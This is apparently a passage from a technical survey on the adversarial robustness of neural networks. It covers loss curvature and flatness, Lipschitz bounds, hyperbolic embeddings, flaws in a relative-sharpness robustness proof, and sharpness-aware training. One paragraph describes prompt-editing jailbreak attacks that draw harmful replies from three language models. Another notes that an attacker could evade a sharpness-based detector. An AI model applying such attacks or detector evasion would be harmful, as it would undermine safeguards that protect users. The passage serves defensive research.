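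The gains also shrink under a longer attack. In another experiment, Li and colleagues combined the projection with a different training loss and attacked the model with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. Accuracy was 43.9% after ten PGD steps and 29.2% after fifty. For adversarial training with the same loss, accuracy fell only from 54.2% to 51.1%. The projection probably improves robustness, but the ten-step result overstates the improvement.

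### What curvature adds to slope

The pullback metric describes only very small changes, because the Jacobian can differ a short distance away. Curvature limits how fast the Jacobian can change.

Most work on this measures the curvature of the loss and not of the embedding. Let ℓ(x) be the loss at input x, g its gradient with respect to the input, and H its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. By Taylor's theorem, there is a point y on the line from x to x + δ such that

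ℓ(x + δ) = ℓ(x) + g · δ + ½ δᵀH(y)δ.

Let r be the length of δ, and let h be the largest spectral norm of H at any point the attacker can reach. The middle term is at most ‖g‖r and the last is at most ½hr², so

ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) ≤ ‖g‖r + ½hr².

If the loss has to rise by t before the label changes, solving for r gives a minimum length for a successful attack:

r ≥ (√(‖g‖² + 2ht) − ‖g‖) / h.

As h approaches zero, the guaranteed radius approaches t/‖g‖. With t = 1 and a gradient norm of 1, the radius is 1 for a loss with no curvature, 0.36 if h is 10, and 0.13 if h is 100. The last is hardly better than the radius of 0.1 for a loss with no curvature and a gradient ten times as steep.

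High curvature weakens the guarantee because the gradient can grow by up to h for each unit of distance from x. Likewise, if the extractor's Jacobian changes by at most h per unit of distance, then ‖J(x)‖ + hr is a local Lipschitz constant for inputs within r of x. Low curvature therefore makes it possible to bound the slope nearby from a measurement at a single point. The curvature is not needed if a Lipschitz constant for the whole neighbourhood is already known.

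In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) measured the curvature of the decision boundary of two small networks at the points closest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in only a few. When they estimated the curved directions from 100 training images, the boundary was also strongly curved along those directions near images the network had not seen. They report that the networks were vulnerable to perturbations along these shared directions and insensitive to perturbations along the rest.

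Even a perfectly flat boundary, such as a linear classifier's, can pass right next to an image.

### Local flatness regularization

In Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), *Adversarial Defense via Local Flatness Regularization*, the word flat refers to slope and not to curvature. They define the local flatness at x as the largest gradient of the loss anywhere within the attacker's reach:

γ(x) = max ‖∇ℓ(y)‖₁, over all y with ‖y − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

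The subscript 1 means the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If an attacker can change every pixel value by up to ε, each entry contributes at most ε times its absolute value. Summing these contributions and integrating along the line from x to the attacked image shows that the loss can rise by at most ε · γ(x). γ is therefore a local Lipschitz constant of the loss for ℓ∞ attacks, and a smaller γ means a flatter loss.

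Training alternates between two steps. The first uses a search similar to PGD to look for the point near each image where the gradient is largest. The second lowers the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the gradient's size at that point. If the search radius is zero, the method reduces to penalising the gradient at the image itself. Adversarial training with FGSM does approximately the same thing, to first order.

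On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the method kept 96.82% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. TRADES kept 95.71%, a defence that makes the loss locally linear kept 95.63%, adversarial training kept 95.37%, and an ordinary network kept 2.04%. These were good results in 2019, but the margins over the other defences are small, MNIST is an easy data set, and the attacks were weaker than those that later became standard.

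Xu and colleagues also argue that local flatness protects a network, rather than local linearity. They plot the loss around two randomly chosen digits, where it looks flat but not linear. Two plots are weak evidence, but the logic is sound, because a function like 0.01 sin(100x) is far from linear and still never changes by more than 0.02.

### Low-curvature networks

Srinivas, Matoba and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, set out to separate curvature from slope. The Hessian norm alone cannot do this, because multiplying a function by ten multiplies both its gradient and its Hessian by ten. They therefore divide one by the other. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, their normalised curvature is

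C(x) = ‖H(x)‖ / ‖g(x)‖.

If the loss is roughly quadratic near x, moving the input a distance r changes the loss by at most about ‖g‖r(1 + rC), where ‖g‖ is the slope at x and C measures the curvature. The bound grows with the slope, and the curvature matters more as r increases.

Computing a Hessian at every training step is expensive, so they limit the curvature through the network's design. Linear layers have no curvature, which leaves the activations. They replace ReLU with a smooth function that has an adjustable sharpness β:

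s(x) = (1/β) · log((1 + e^(βx)) / 2).

For large β, this activation function is close to ReLU, and as β approaches zero it becomes the straight line x/2. Its normalised curvature is at most β. The network learns a β for each activation layer, and training penalises large values. Because steep early layers amplify the curvature of later ones, the design also limits the slope of every linear layer.

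They trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and attacked them with ℓ2 PGD. All the networks below had a clean accuracy of about 77%. The last two columns give accuracy under attacks of length 0.1 and 0.2.

| Training | Gradient norm | Normalised curvature | Attack 0.1 | Attack 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Curvature penalty | 22.0 | 70 | 39.7% | 17.7% |
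| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| Both penalties | 9.9 | 25 | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 64.7% | 45.0% |

In this experiment, robustness came mostly from a small gradient. The curvature penalty cut the curvature to about a quarter but added only about two points of accuracy under attack, while the gradient penalty added more than twenty. The network trained with the curvature penalty has similar curvature to the adversarially trained one, but its gradient is nearly three times as large, and it does 25 points worse at an attack length of 0.1.

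Penalising curvature helped once the slope was small. Adding the curvature penalty to the gradient penalty gained 2.3 points for changes of length 0.1 and 4.6 for changes of length 0.2, which fits the prediction that curvature matters more for larger changes. The combination took about 350 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 500 for adversarial training. However, the attacks were small, and the adversarial training was light, with changes of length 0.1 and three PGD steps.

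The two quantities are hard to separate in practice, since the gradient penalty also lowered the curvature by two thirds. Srinivas and colleagues suggest this is because part of the loss's Hessian comes from the slope of the scores, so reducing that slope also reduces the curvature of the loss, even if the network itself is no closer to linear.

They also call low curvature necessary for ℓ2 robustness, which does not follow from their bound. The bound is an upper limit on the change in the loss, so it shows that low curvature and a small gradient are together sufficient. It does not show that high curvature must cause a large change. The function 0.01 sin(100x) has a second derivative as large as 100, yet it stays between -0.01 and 0.01.

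### Later findings on curvature

Training on noisy images also lowers curvature. If we add random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel, the gradient term averages to zero and the loss rises on average by about ½σ² times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. A network that does well on noisy images must keep this sum small. *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection* (Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues, 2024) proves a link between noise training and smaller eigenvalues, and also proves a converse, that lower curvature makes the network's features more stable under Gaussian noise.

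This result is about random noise, and attacks can be much worse. If the gradient is zero and only one of 3,072 directions has any curvature, an attack along that direction raises the loss about 3,072 times as much as random noise of the same length does on average.

Too little curvature can also reduce robustness. According to *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), adversarially trained networks were most robust when the largest second derivative of their activation function was between 4 and 10, and robustness fell on either side. The paper's explanation for the drop above 10 involves the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, not the input. Below 4, the activations may be too close to linear for the network to fit a robust boundary.

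Another measure is how sharply the path of embeddings turns over a sequence of images, such as the frames of a video. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) compares several versions of the 50-layer network ResNet50. Adversarial training made the path straighter than that of the raw images. A design that makes the network insensitive to shifts barely straightened the path, and training to withstand image corruptions did not straighten it. Straight paths therefore seem to accompany adversarial robustness in particular, but this is a correlation, and the embedding can still change steeply in directions across a straight path.

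### A flat loss can hide a steep extractor

Yu, Gao and Xu suggest in *LAFEAT* that a loss can be flat with respect to the input while the features inside the network are not. This challenges the assumption behind loss-flattening methods that a flat loss reflects stable features. Their attack trains a new classifier on the output of an intermediate layer of the network, then uses PGD to find image changes that fool the new classifier. They applied a version of this attack to seven published defences that had reported high accuracy under PGD. The changed images also fooled the original networks, often much more successfully than PGD on the final output had.

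As a one-dimensional example, let the extractor be φ(x) = 100x, and let the label change when φ falls below zero. The usual loss for the correct class is then log(1 + e^(−φ)). At x = 0.3 the embedding is 30, the slope of the loss is about 10⁻¹¹ in size, and its curvature is also tiny. The loss looks flat by either measure, yet the extractor has a slope of 100 and a change of just over 0.3 in x flips the label. An attack that follows the loss gradient may stall because the gradient is so small, but one that follows the embedding can easily flip the label.

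The loss flattens in this way whenever a network is confident. Srinivas and colleagues found that the average gradient of the loss was more than ten times as large on test images as on training images, which the network had learned to classify with high confidence. The extractor was the same in both cases, so a small loss gradient at the training images is poor evidence that the extractor's slope is small.

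Xu and colleagues' measure of local flatness avoids part of this problem because it uses the largest gradient in the neighbourhood of x, not just the gradient at x. In the example, a wide enough neighbourhood would include the steep part of the loss near x = 0. But their training relies on a gradient search to find where the gradient is largest, and that search can stall for the same reason an attack can.

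The *LAFEAT* result is consistent with other cases of defences failing under stronger attacks. In the AutoAttack re-test that Khan and colleagues cite, accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points for eight of the 49 defences. This objection does not apply to a bound on φ itself, because the bound limits how far the embedding can move regardless of the shape of the loss.

### Preserving distances

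A small slope alone allows the embeddings to collapse together. Preserving distances rules this out, because inputs that are far apart must then have embeddings that are far apart.

Beshkov, Verhellen and Lepperød (2022), in *Isometric Representations in Neural Networks Improve Robustness*, add a penalty for this to the usual classification loss. An isometry is a map that preserves all distances. For each pair of images in a training batch that belong to the same class, the penalty is

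(‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ − ‖φ(xᵢ) − φ(xⱼ)‖)².

They average these terms and multiply by a weight β. The penalty applies only to pairs within the same class, so the network can still move the classes apart. Applying it to every pair would not be useful, because a map that preserves all distances between points in Euclidean space can only rotate, reflect and shift them. A linear head on top would then be no better than a linear classifier on the raw pixels.

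The first test used two interlocked rings in three dimensions, one for each class. With the penalty, the network separated the rings and kept the distances within each ring almost unchanged, which is possible because its layers have more than three dimensions. Without the penalty, the network also classified the rings but pulled the points of each ring closer together.

On MNIST, they trained a network with four layers of 100 neurons at six values of β. Accuracy under both FGSM and PGD improved clearly as β rose. Clean accuracy fell:

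| β | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 97.0% | 96.9% | 96.9% | 96.7% | 95.9% | 88.2% |

A weight of 1 lowers accuracy by about one point, and a weight of 10 lowers it by nearly nine. The network is small and was trained for only five passes through the data, and the PGD attack took only ten steps. The result therefore shows a trend but doesn't establish a competitive defence.

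Beshkov and colleagues explain the improvement through the Lipschitz constant. An isometry has a constant of 1, so its derivatives are bounded, which weakens attacks that rely on the gradient. The argument is correct for an exact isometry, but the trained network is not one. The penalty compares images of the same class, which differ by much more than an adversarial change, so it does not measure the effect of a slight change to a single image. It also does not constrain the network in the region between classes, where the decision boundary lies. An exact isometry would be impossible if the images of a class varied in more than 100 directions, since the embedding has only 100 coordinates.

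Beshkov and colleagues themselves point out that the Lipschitz constant of the ordinary network they compare against is unknown. If it were below 1 almost everywhere, except at a few points where the network tears the data apart, the ordinary network should be robust too, and the improvement would need another explanation. Their ring experiment gives this possibility some support, because the ordinary network shrank distances within each class. Measuring the Jacobian norms of both networks near the test images would help to check this.

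Certifying a radius of ε/L requires only a margin and an upper limit on how much the extractor stretches distances, so the extractor does not have to preserve them. Accordingly, the penalty that Khan and colleagues use is zero unless the extractor stretches a distance by more than the chosen limit.

### Euclidean and hyperbolic embeddings

A flat space can also mean a Euclidean one. Hyperbolic space has negative curvature, and its volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. This suits tree-like data, where the number of branches multiplies at each level. The Poincaré ball is a common model that represents the whole space inside a ball, with distances stretched towards the edge. In a ball of radius 1, the hyperbolic length of a small step at position z is 2/(1 − ‖z‖²) times its ordinary length. This factor is 2 at the centre and about 10.5 at ‖z‖ = 0.9.

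A small Euclidean movement near the edge is a large hyperbolic one, but distances to the decision boundary grow as well, so this scaling factor alone doesn't determine whether hyperbolic embeddings are more fragile. Published comparisons provide little evidence that Euclidean embeddings resist attack better.

Only one finding somewhat favours Euclidean space. *Fully Hyperbolic Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (2023) reports that hybrid networks, which have a Euclidean extractor and a hyperbolic output layer, can be more susceptible to attack than fully Euclidean networks. The paper does not present this as an advantage of Euclidean space in general, and it notes earlier work in which hyperbolic models were robust.

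Other comparisons favour hyperbolic space slightly or find no difference. In *Poincaré ResNet* (2023), a fully hyperbolic 32-layer network withstood FGSM on CIFAR-10 better than its Euclidean counterpart. *Adversarial Attacks on Hyperbolic Networks* (van Spengler, Zahálka and Mettes, 2024) found hyperbolic and Euclidean networks about equally robust with 20 layers, but the hyperbolic network was notably more robust with 32. Under attack, the hyperbolic networks more often misclassified dogs as cats, while the Euclidean networks more often misclassified trucks as ships.

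Standard attacks assume Euclidean geometry, so they may be weak against hyperbolic networks. Van Spengler and colleagues therefore designed attacks that follow hyperbolic distances, but the results hardly changed. They think this is because hyperbolic space is nearly Euclidean at the scale of an adversarial change. They also think the different geometries lead the networks to learn different patterns. All of these networks were small, and none of the comparisons provides a certificate.

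Keeping hyperbolic embeddings away from the edge of the space seems to make networks more robust. *Clipped Hyperbolic Classifiers Are Super-Hyperbolic Classifiers* (2021) reports tests of networks that do this by limiting the length of the embedding before mapping it into hyperbolic space. With adversarial training, they were about as robust as Euclidean networks. In an MNIST test with FGSM attacks several times larger than those used in training, they were more robust than Euclidean networks and much more robust than hyperbolic networks without the limit. The length of the embedding may therefore have mattered more than the geometry.

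A Lipschitz bound doesn't require Euclidean space either, since the composition theorem also holds for other distances. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks on Hadamard Manifolds* (Murari, Ghirardelli and colleagues, 2026) constructs networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 on a family of spaces whose curvature is zero or negative, including hyperbolic space. Its classifiers on the two-dimensional Poincaré disk were robust to changes measured in hyperbolic distance.

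## What has been proved and measured about a loss that is flat at the embedding layer?

The head multiplies the embedding by a weight matrix, so changing the embedding can have exactly the same effect on the scores as changing the matrix. A loss that is flat with respect to the weights can therefore be relevant to attacks that change only the input. One line of research uses this fact to infer adversarial robustness from a flat loss. Its proofs have gaps, and its experiments suggest that a flat loss often reflects little more than the network's confidence.

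### Exchanging an embedding change for a weight change

Let z be the embedding of an input x, let W be the head's weight matrix with one row per class, and let A be any square matrix of matching size. Then

W(z + Az) = (W + WA)z.

Because W(z + Az) = (W + WA)z, moving the embedding from z to z + Az with the weights fixed gives the same scores, and therefore the same loss, as moving the weights from W to W + WA with the embedding fixed. So if the loss barely changes under this change in the weights, it also barely changes under the matching change in the embedding.

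Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, used this identity to study how well a network's training performance carries over to new data. Their measure of flatness combines the weights with the Hessian H of the average training loss, taken with respect to W. If wₛ is row s of W, and Hₛₜ is the block of H that involves rows s and t, the measure is

Σ (wₛ · wₜ) × tr(Hₛₜ), summed over all pairs of rows s and t.

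Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula includes the weights because the Hessian by itself depends on the scale of the embeddings. Multiplying every embedding by ten and dividing the head's weights by ten leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but the trace grows a hundredfold. The products of weights shrink by the same factor, so the measure stays the same.

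Their main theorem for embeddings bounds how much random changes to the embeddings affect the loss. Suppose each training embedding moves by a fraction Δ of its length, in a direction set by a random rotation or reflection. If the weights W are at a local minimum of the training loss, and the true labels stay the same within that distance, the average loss changes by at most Δ²/(2m) times the flatness measure, plus terms of order Δ³, where m is the number of coordinates in the embedding.

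The measure correlated with the gap between training and test performance more strongly than four other measures did in a test on 110 versions of LeNet5, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence about generalisation. But the measure averages over random directions, so it is a poor guide to robustness against an attacker, who looks for the worst direction for each image.

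### Relative sharpness and confidence

Two later papers apply this approach to attacks: Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *The Uncanny Valley*, and a fuller treatment by Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, which the ICLR conference published in 2026. Both use a simpler quantity that is never smaller than the measure of Petzka and colleagues. They call it relative sharpness, because a low value means a flat loss:

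κ = ‖W‖² × tr(H).

In this section, ‖W‖² is the sum of the squares of all the head's weights. For a single image and the usual cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class, Walter and colleagues derive a closed form. If pⱼ is the probability that the network gives to class j, then

κ = ‖W‖² × Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) × ‖z‖².

The three factors are the size of the weights, a confidence term and the squared length of the embedding. With two classes and a confidence of 0.9, the confidence term is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. At a confidence of 0.99 it is 0.0198, about a ninth as large. It is largest, at 0.5, when the two classes are equally likely, which is at the decision boundary.

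The formula does not include the true label, so the confidence term is the same whether the network gives probability 0.99 to the correct label or to a wrong one, although the loss is 0.01 in the first case and 4.6 in the second.

We can also lower the relative sharpness κ without changing any predicted label. If the head has no bias, multiplying its weights by 2.09 raises a two-class confidence from 0.9 to 0.99. The squared weights grow by a factor of 4.4 and the confidence term shrinks by a factor of 9.1, so κ falls by about half. Multiplying the original weights by ten divides κ by about three million. Walter and colleagues prove that scaling up the weights also lowers any sharpness measure that grows at most polynomially with the weights and shrinks at least as fast as some power of the Hessian, because confidence approaches certainty exponentially fast.

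Relative sharpness can also rise while the network's predictions stay the same. In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) adds the same vector to every class's weights. This changes all the scores by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same, but ‖W‖² can become arbitrarily large. The weight vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) from the earlier score-margin example have ‖W‖² = 202. Subtracting their shared part leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), with ‖W‖² = 2. Both pairs give identical predictions, but the first has 101 times the relative sharpness of the second. To fix this, Opazo subtracts the average weight vector before computing κ, which gives the lowest value that any such shift can reach. The measure of Petzka and colleagues does not have this problem.

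### How the proof gets from the input to the loss

Suppose an attacker moves the input from x to x′, a distance of at most ρ. If the extractor has Lipschitz constant L, the embedding z of x moves by at most Lρ. Let Δ be the distance the embedding moves divided by the length of z. If z has length at least r, then Δ is at most Lρ/r. Some rotation or reflection A turns z into the direction of the move, so the new embedding is z + ΔAz.

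By the identity above, the loss at x′ equals the loss at x with the head's weights changed from W to W + ΔWA. A Taylor expansion in the weights then bounds the change in the loss by

Δ · ‖W‖ · ‖∇ℓ‖ + ½Δ²κ + R,

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to W. The middle term relies on the fact that this Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, so its largest eigenvalue cannot exceed its trace. R stands for everything of third order and above. Walter and colleagues bound it by Δ³kmL³/24, where k is the number of classes. They then remove the first term on the grounds that the gradient is zero at a minimum, and replace Δ by its largest possible value, Lρ/r.

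The result is their Proposition 8. It has these conditions:

- Every input has length at most 1.
- The extractor is L-Lipschitz, and the embedding has length at least r.
- The loss is cross-entropy, computed from a linear head without a bias.
- The head's weights are at a minimum of the loss.

For every x′ within ρ of x, the proposition then states that

ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x) ≤ (L²κ / 2r²) · ρ² + (kmL⁶ / 24r³) · ρ³.

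Proposition 9 extends this to a whole data set. It assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the average loss over the data and keeps the other conditions. It concerns how far an attacker can move any input before the loss rises by more than a tolerance t. Walter and colleagues call two points within this distance robust in terms of loss, which does not guarantee that they have the same label.

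### The radius for a perfectly flat loss

As κ approaches zero, the quadratic term disappears and the cubic term alone sets the radius:

ρ = (r/L) × (24t / (kmL³))^(1/3).

This limit follows from Proposition 8, but the paper's formula for other values of κ doesn't. That formula adds a term proportional to t^(1/3)/(Lκ^(1/3)) to one proportional to rkmL²/κ. It would give a nonzero radius even when the tolerance is zero, and the second term grows with L. The error arises because the appendix divides the cubic equation by the wrong coefficient. Solving the equation in Proposition 8 directly gives a radius of about (r/L)√(2t/κ) when the quadratic term dominates.

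For a network with 10 classes, 512 embedding coordinates, r = 1 and t = log 10 (about 2.3), the table gives the radius that Proposition 8 implies.

| Relative sharpness | Radius at L = 1 | Radius at L = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.067 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.0022 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.0022 |
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.0022 |

At L = 1, flattening the loss completely roughly triples the radius from the top row, but at L = 10 it makes almost no difference. When the loss is completely flat, the radius is inversely proportional to the square of L, so an extractor with ten times the Lipschitz constant has a hundredth of the radius. Even if the proposition were sound, a flat loss would guarantee only a very small radius unless L were also small.

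The condition that inputs have length at most 1 makes these numbers even worse. A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1 can have a length up to √3,072, or about 55. Scaling all the images down to meet the condition multiplies L by about 55. An extractor with a constant of 1 in ordinary pixel units then has a limiting radius of about 0.004 in those units, roughly a change of one brightness level in a single pixel value.

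The tolerance of log 10 is also too large to guarantee the right label. A loss above log k implies a wrong label, since the true class then has a probability below 1/k, but the label can also be wrong at a lower loss. If the true class has a probability of 0.4 and another class has 0.6, the label is wrong and the loss is only 0.92. The loss has to stay below log 2, or about 0.69, to rule this out. With t = log 2, which still assumes a starting loss of nearly zero, the limiting radii in the table fall from 0.22 to 0.15 and from 0.0022 to 0.0015.

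### The missing first-order term

At a minimum of the average training loss, the gradients of the individual examples add up to zero, but they need not each be zero. Opazo points out that Proposition 9 assumes only that the gradients add up to zero, yet relies on each one being zero. Proposition 8 assumes a minimum for the single example, but with cross-entropy no such minimum exists at finite weights if the embedding is non-zero, because the loss can always fall further.

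This step was harmless for Petzka and colleagues because they apply the same random change to every example and then average. The first-order effects cancel both over the data and over random directions. An attacker chooses a separate direction for each image, so the effects don't cancel in either way.

Opazo's counterexample has one input coordinate and an extractor that returns its input unchanged, so L = 1. The training set contains the input 1 three times, twice with class 1 and once with class 0. The best head gives class 1 a probability of 2/3, and weights of 0 and log 2 achieve this. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss for class 1 by 0.00232. Proposition 8's formula allows a rise of only 0.000011, which is more than 210 times too small. Almost all of the rise comes from the slope of the loss at this input, which is log 2 × 1/3, or 0.231, multiplied by the distance of 0.01.

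The missing first-order term also matters in trained networks. Opazo tested five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, moving the embeddings of 2,048 test images in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For moves of a thousandth of the embedding's length, the first-order term was typically 10.6 times the quadratic term. The true rise in the loss exceeded the quadratic term in every case for moves up to three thousandths of the embedding's length, and in 98% of cases for moves of a hundredth. When Opazo used the quadratic term alone to compute a radius for a loss tolerance of 0.1, the loss could rise by more than 0.1 within that radius for 24% of the image–network pairs.

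### The cubic term is too small as well

The bound is still invalid with the first-order term restored, because its cubic term omits the norm of the weights. The Taylor expansion perturbs the weights by ΔWA, which has length Δ‖W‖, but the remainder uses Δ as the length. A correct third-order term would have to grow with ‖W‖³.

For example, suppose the inputs lie on a circle of radius 1 in the plane and the extractor returns them unchanged, so that L = r = 1. The two classes have weight vectors (0, 100) and (0, −100). At the input (0.995, 0.1), the scores are 10 and −10, so the network is almost certain of its answer, and relative sharpness is only about 0.00008.

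An attacker who moves the input to (0.995, −0.1), a distance of 0.2, reverses the scores and raises the loss from almost zero to 20. Even with the first-order term restored, the three terms together allow a rise of only 0.0013. Proposition 9 would give a limiting radius of 1.6 for a tolerance of log 2, but the label changes after a move of about 0.1.

Opazo's replacement bound avoids both problems. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding, and let D be the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. For every move v of the embedding,

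ℓ(z + v) − ℓ(z) ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖v‖ + (D²/8) · ‖v‖².

This holds at any weights, not just at a minimum, and for inputs and embeddings of any length. Solving for the distance at which the right-hand side reaches t gives a safe radius in embedding space:

2t / (‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + D²t/2)).

Dividing the radius in embedding space by the Lipschitz constant L gives a radius in input space. In the circle example with t = log 2, this radius is 0.012, which is correct but conservative, since the true distance to the boundary is 0.1. Opazo checked the bound against 71,680 measured loss changes in the five ResNets, and none violated it. The bound was within about 4% of the true rise in loss for the smallest moves, but typically 38 times too large for moves of a hundredth of the embedding's length.

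Relative sharpness does not appear in the repaired bound. High confidence makes g small but leaves D unchanged, and multiplying the head's weights by a large number shrinks the safe radius. A label can be guaranteed without using the loss, since the embedding margin of a linear head has an exact formula and can be divided by L directly.

### What happens when the head's weights grow

Walter and colleagues tested their theory on four convolutional networks: ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-4, DenseNet-121 and VGG-11. They trained each on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 100 passes through the data. To vary the sharpness without retraining, they multiplied the head's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. They then attacked the original networks with 25 small PGD steps, up to an ℓ2 distance of 0.025, and measured the loss of each rescaled network at every point along the attack's path. The attack was so weak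 that the main network, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, still labelled 90.33% of the test images correctly.

Larger factors made the loss rise less along most paths. With a factor of 50, the loss in a typical example stayed almost constant for many steps and then rose sharply. The paper calls the flat stretch a basin and the point where it ends the take-off point. On CIFAR-10, images with a lower relative sharpness at the start tended to have wider basins; the correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100.

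Rescaling the weights of a head without a bias cannot move a label boundary. Like temperature scaling, it multiplies every score by the same positive number, so every input keeps its label and the nearest input with a different label is exactly as far away as before. The results above therefore do not show that flatness protects a network, though they appear to.

Rescaling the weights changes the shape of the loss but doesn't move the point where the label changes. Suppose the true class leads by 0.2 at one input and trails by 0.2 at another. At the original scale, the loss rises from 0.60 to 0.80 between them. With the weights multiplied by 50, it rises from 0.00005 to 10. As the factor grows, the point where the loss starts to rise steeply gets closer to the point where the label changes. The width of the flat region then measures how far an attack has to go to change the label, which is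 the same distance as before rescaling.

The correlation between sharpness and basin width has a similar explanation. An image with a large margin between its scores has high confidence and therefore low relative sharpness. If the extractor's slope is similar across images, a larger margin also takes a larger perturbation to erase, so the basin is wider. Because both quantities depend on the margin, the correlation does not show that flatness itself adds any protection.

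A comparison with adversarial training supports the same conclusion. Walter and colleagues repeated the experiment on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, with a stronger attack that reached an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. They report basins about 20 times as wide but a similar Hessian trace, about 1.0 compared with 0.6 for the ordinary network, so the much more robust network had a slightly less flat loss. They attribute the difference mainly to the lower confidence of adversarially trained networks.

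### Rescaling can hide adversarial examples from an attack

The paper's clearest warning is that rescaling can make a network look perfectly robust without any training, if it is judged only by its accuracy under attack. Under a standard ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 with ten PGD steps, ResNet-18 accuracy was 0% at the original scale and 93%, the same as on clean images, with the head's weights multiplied by 100.

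Every adversarial example that Walter and colleagues had found at the original scale also fooled the rescaled networks, because rescaling doesn't change the predicted labels. The attack failed on the rescaled networks because it follows the gradient of the loss, which had nearly vanished. If the true class's logit leads by 10, scaling by 100 makes the lead 1,000, and the probability of the other class becomes about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Standard computer arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow.

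*LAFEAT* exploits the same weakness in other defences. Walter and colleagues found a strong correlation across these scales between low relative sharpness and high accuracy under PGD, but because of this weakness, the correlation is not evidence of robustness.

### Flat regions around adversarial examples

The rescaling experiments use small attacks that mostly do not change the predicted label, while *The Uncanny Valley* follows stronger attacks past the point where the label changes. It uses the same four architectures and two data sets, and attacks the networks with ten steps of PGD under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. At each step, the paper records the network's loss and relative sharpness at the partly changed image.

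On CIFAR-10, relative sharpness rose quickly, peaked at around the third step and then fell to almost zero, while the loss continued to climb. The peak marks the decision boundary, where the network is least certain. Walter and colleagues call the flat region beyond it the uncanny valley, where the network gives the wrong label with great confidence. On CIFAR-100, the unmodified images already had fairly high sharpness, but the attacks also ended in flat regions.

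The closed form explains this pattern. As an attack lowers the probability of the true class from 0.99 to 0.5 and then to 0.01, the two-class confidence term rises from 0.0198 to 0.5 and then falls back to 0.0198. The embedding's length also affects κ, but the confidence term outweighs it when the network is nearly certain. We therefore cannot tell from a flat loss at an image whether the network's answer is correct.

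Adversarial training moved the flat regions with wrong labels further away but did not remove them. The researchers trained eight versions of WideResNet-28-4 on each data set, with training attacks from 1/255 to 8/255. Under a test attack of 12/255, the attacked inputs stayed in the sharp region for the most strongly trained versions. With a limit of 24/255 and 50 attack steps, the inputs reached flat regions with wrong labels in those networks too.

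The later paper also finds the pattern outside the head. It estimates relative sharpness at four earlier layers of WideResNet-28-4 on 500 images, and the same rise and fall appears in each. A calculation supports this by showing that, in a ReLU network, the second derivatives of the loss at earlier layers all derive from those at the output, so they are zero if the output ones are. The calculation applies only away from the points where a ReLU switches on or off, and it limits the curvature of the loss but not the slope of the extractor.

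Results for language models are weaker. *The Uncanny Valley* tests three models from 2023, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco, each with about seven billion parameters, using an attack that edits the prompt to obtain a harmful reply. Averaged over 100 requests, sharpness rose and then slowly fell for Vicuna. The pattern was fainter for Guanaco, and attacks on Llama 2 stayed in relatively sharp regions. Some individual attacks on each model followed the full pattern. The researchers suspect that stronger attacks would reach flat regions more often.

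Since strongly attacked images end up in unusually flat regions, flatness might help to detect them. A simple threshold on relative sharpness separated clean from attacked CIFAR-10 images with 92% accuracy for WideResNet-28-4. Walter and colleagues treat this result as preliminary. An attacker who knows about the threshold could stop the attack once the image's sharpness is typical of clean images, so a real test would need attacks designed to evade detection.

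The two papers draw somewhat different conclusions from similar evidence. The 2024 paper argues that flatness together with a small Lipschitz constant makes a network robust. The later paper concludes that flatness protects only locally, within a basin, and rejects the simple claim that flat minima make networks more robust. It calls for a new measure that separates the stability of the extractor from the confidence of the head. The evidence for needing such a measure is stronger than the evidence for the local guarantee, because the guarantee's proof fails and the rescaling experiments do not separate the effect of flatness from that of the margin.

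### Sharpness-aware training

Training for flatness may still improve robustness, because it changes the extractor as well as the head. The best-known method is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each training step, SAM finds a small change to the weights that raises the loss as much as possible, computes the gradient at the changed weights, and uses it to update the original weights. It does not modify the images.

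*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) compares SAM with adversarial training and with ordinary training using the Adam optimiser. The last column shows accuracy under AutoAttack with ℓ2 changes of up to 32/255, or about 0.125.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| SAM | 78.7% | 25.4% |
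| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 58.3% | 52.4% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 64.2% | 57.5% |

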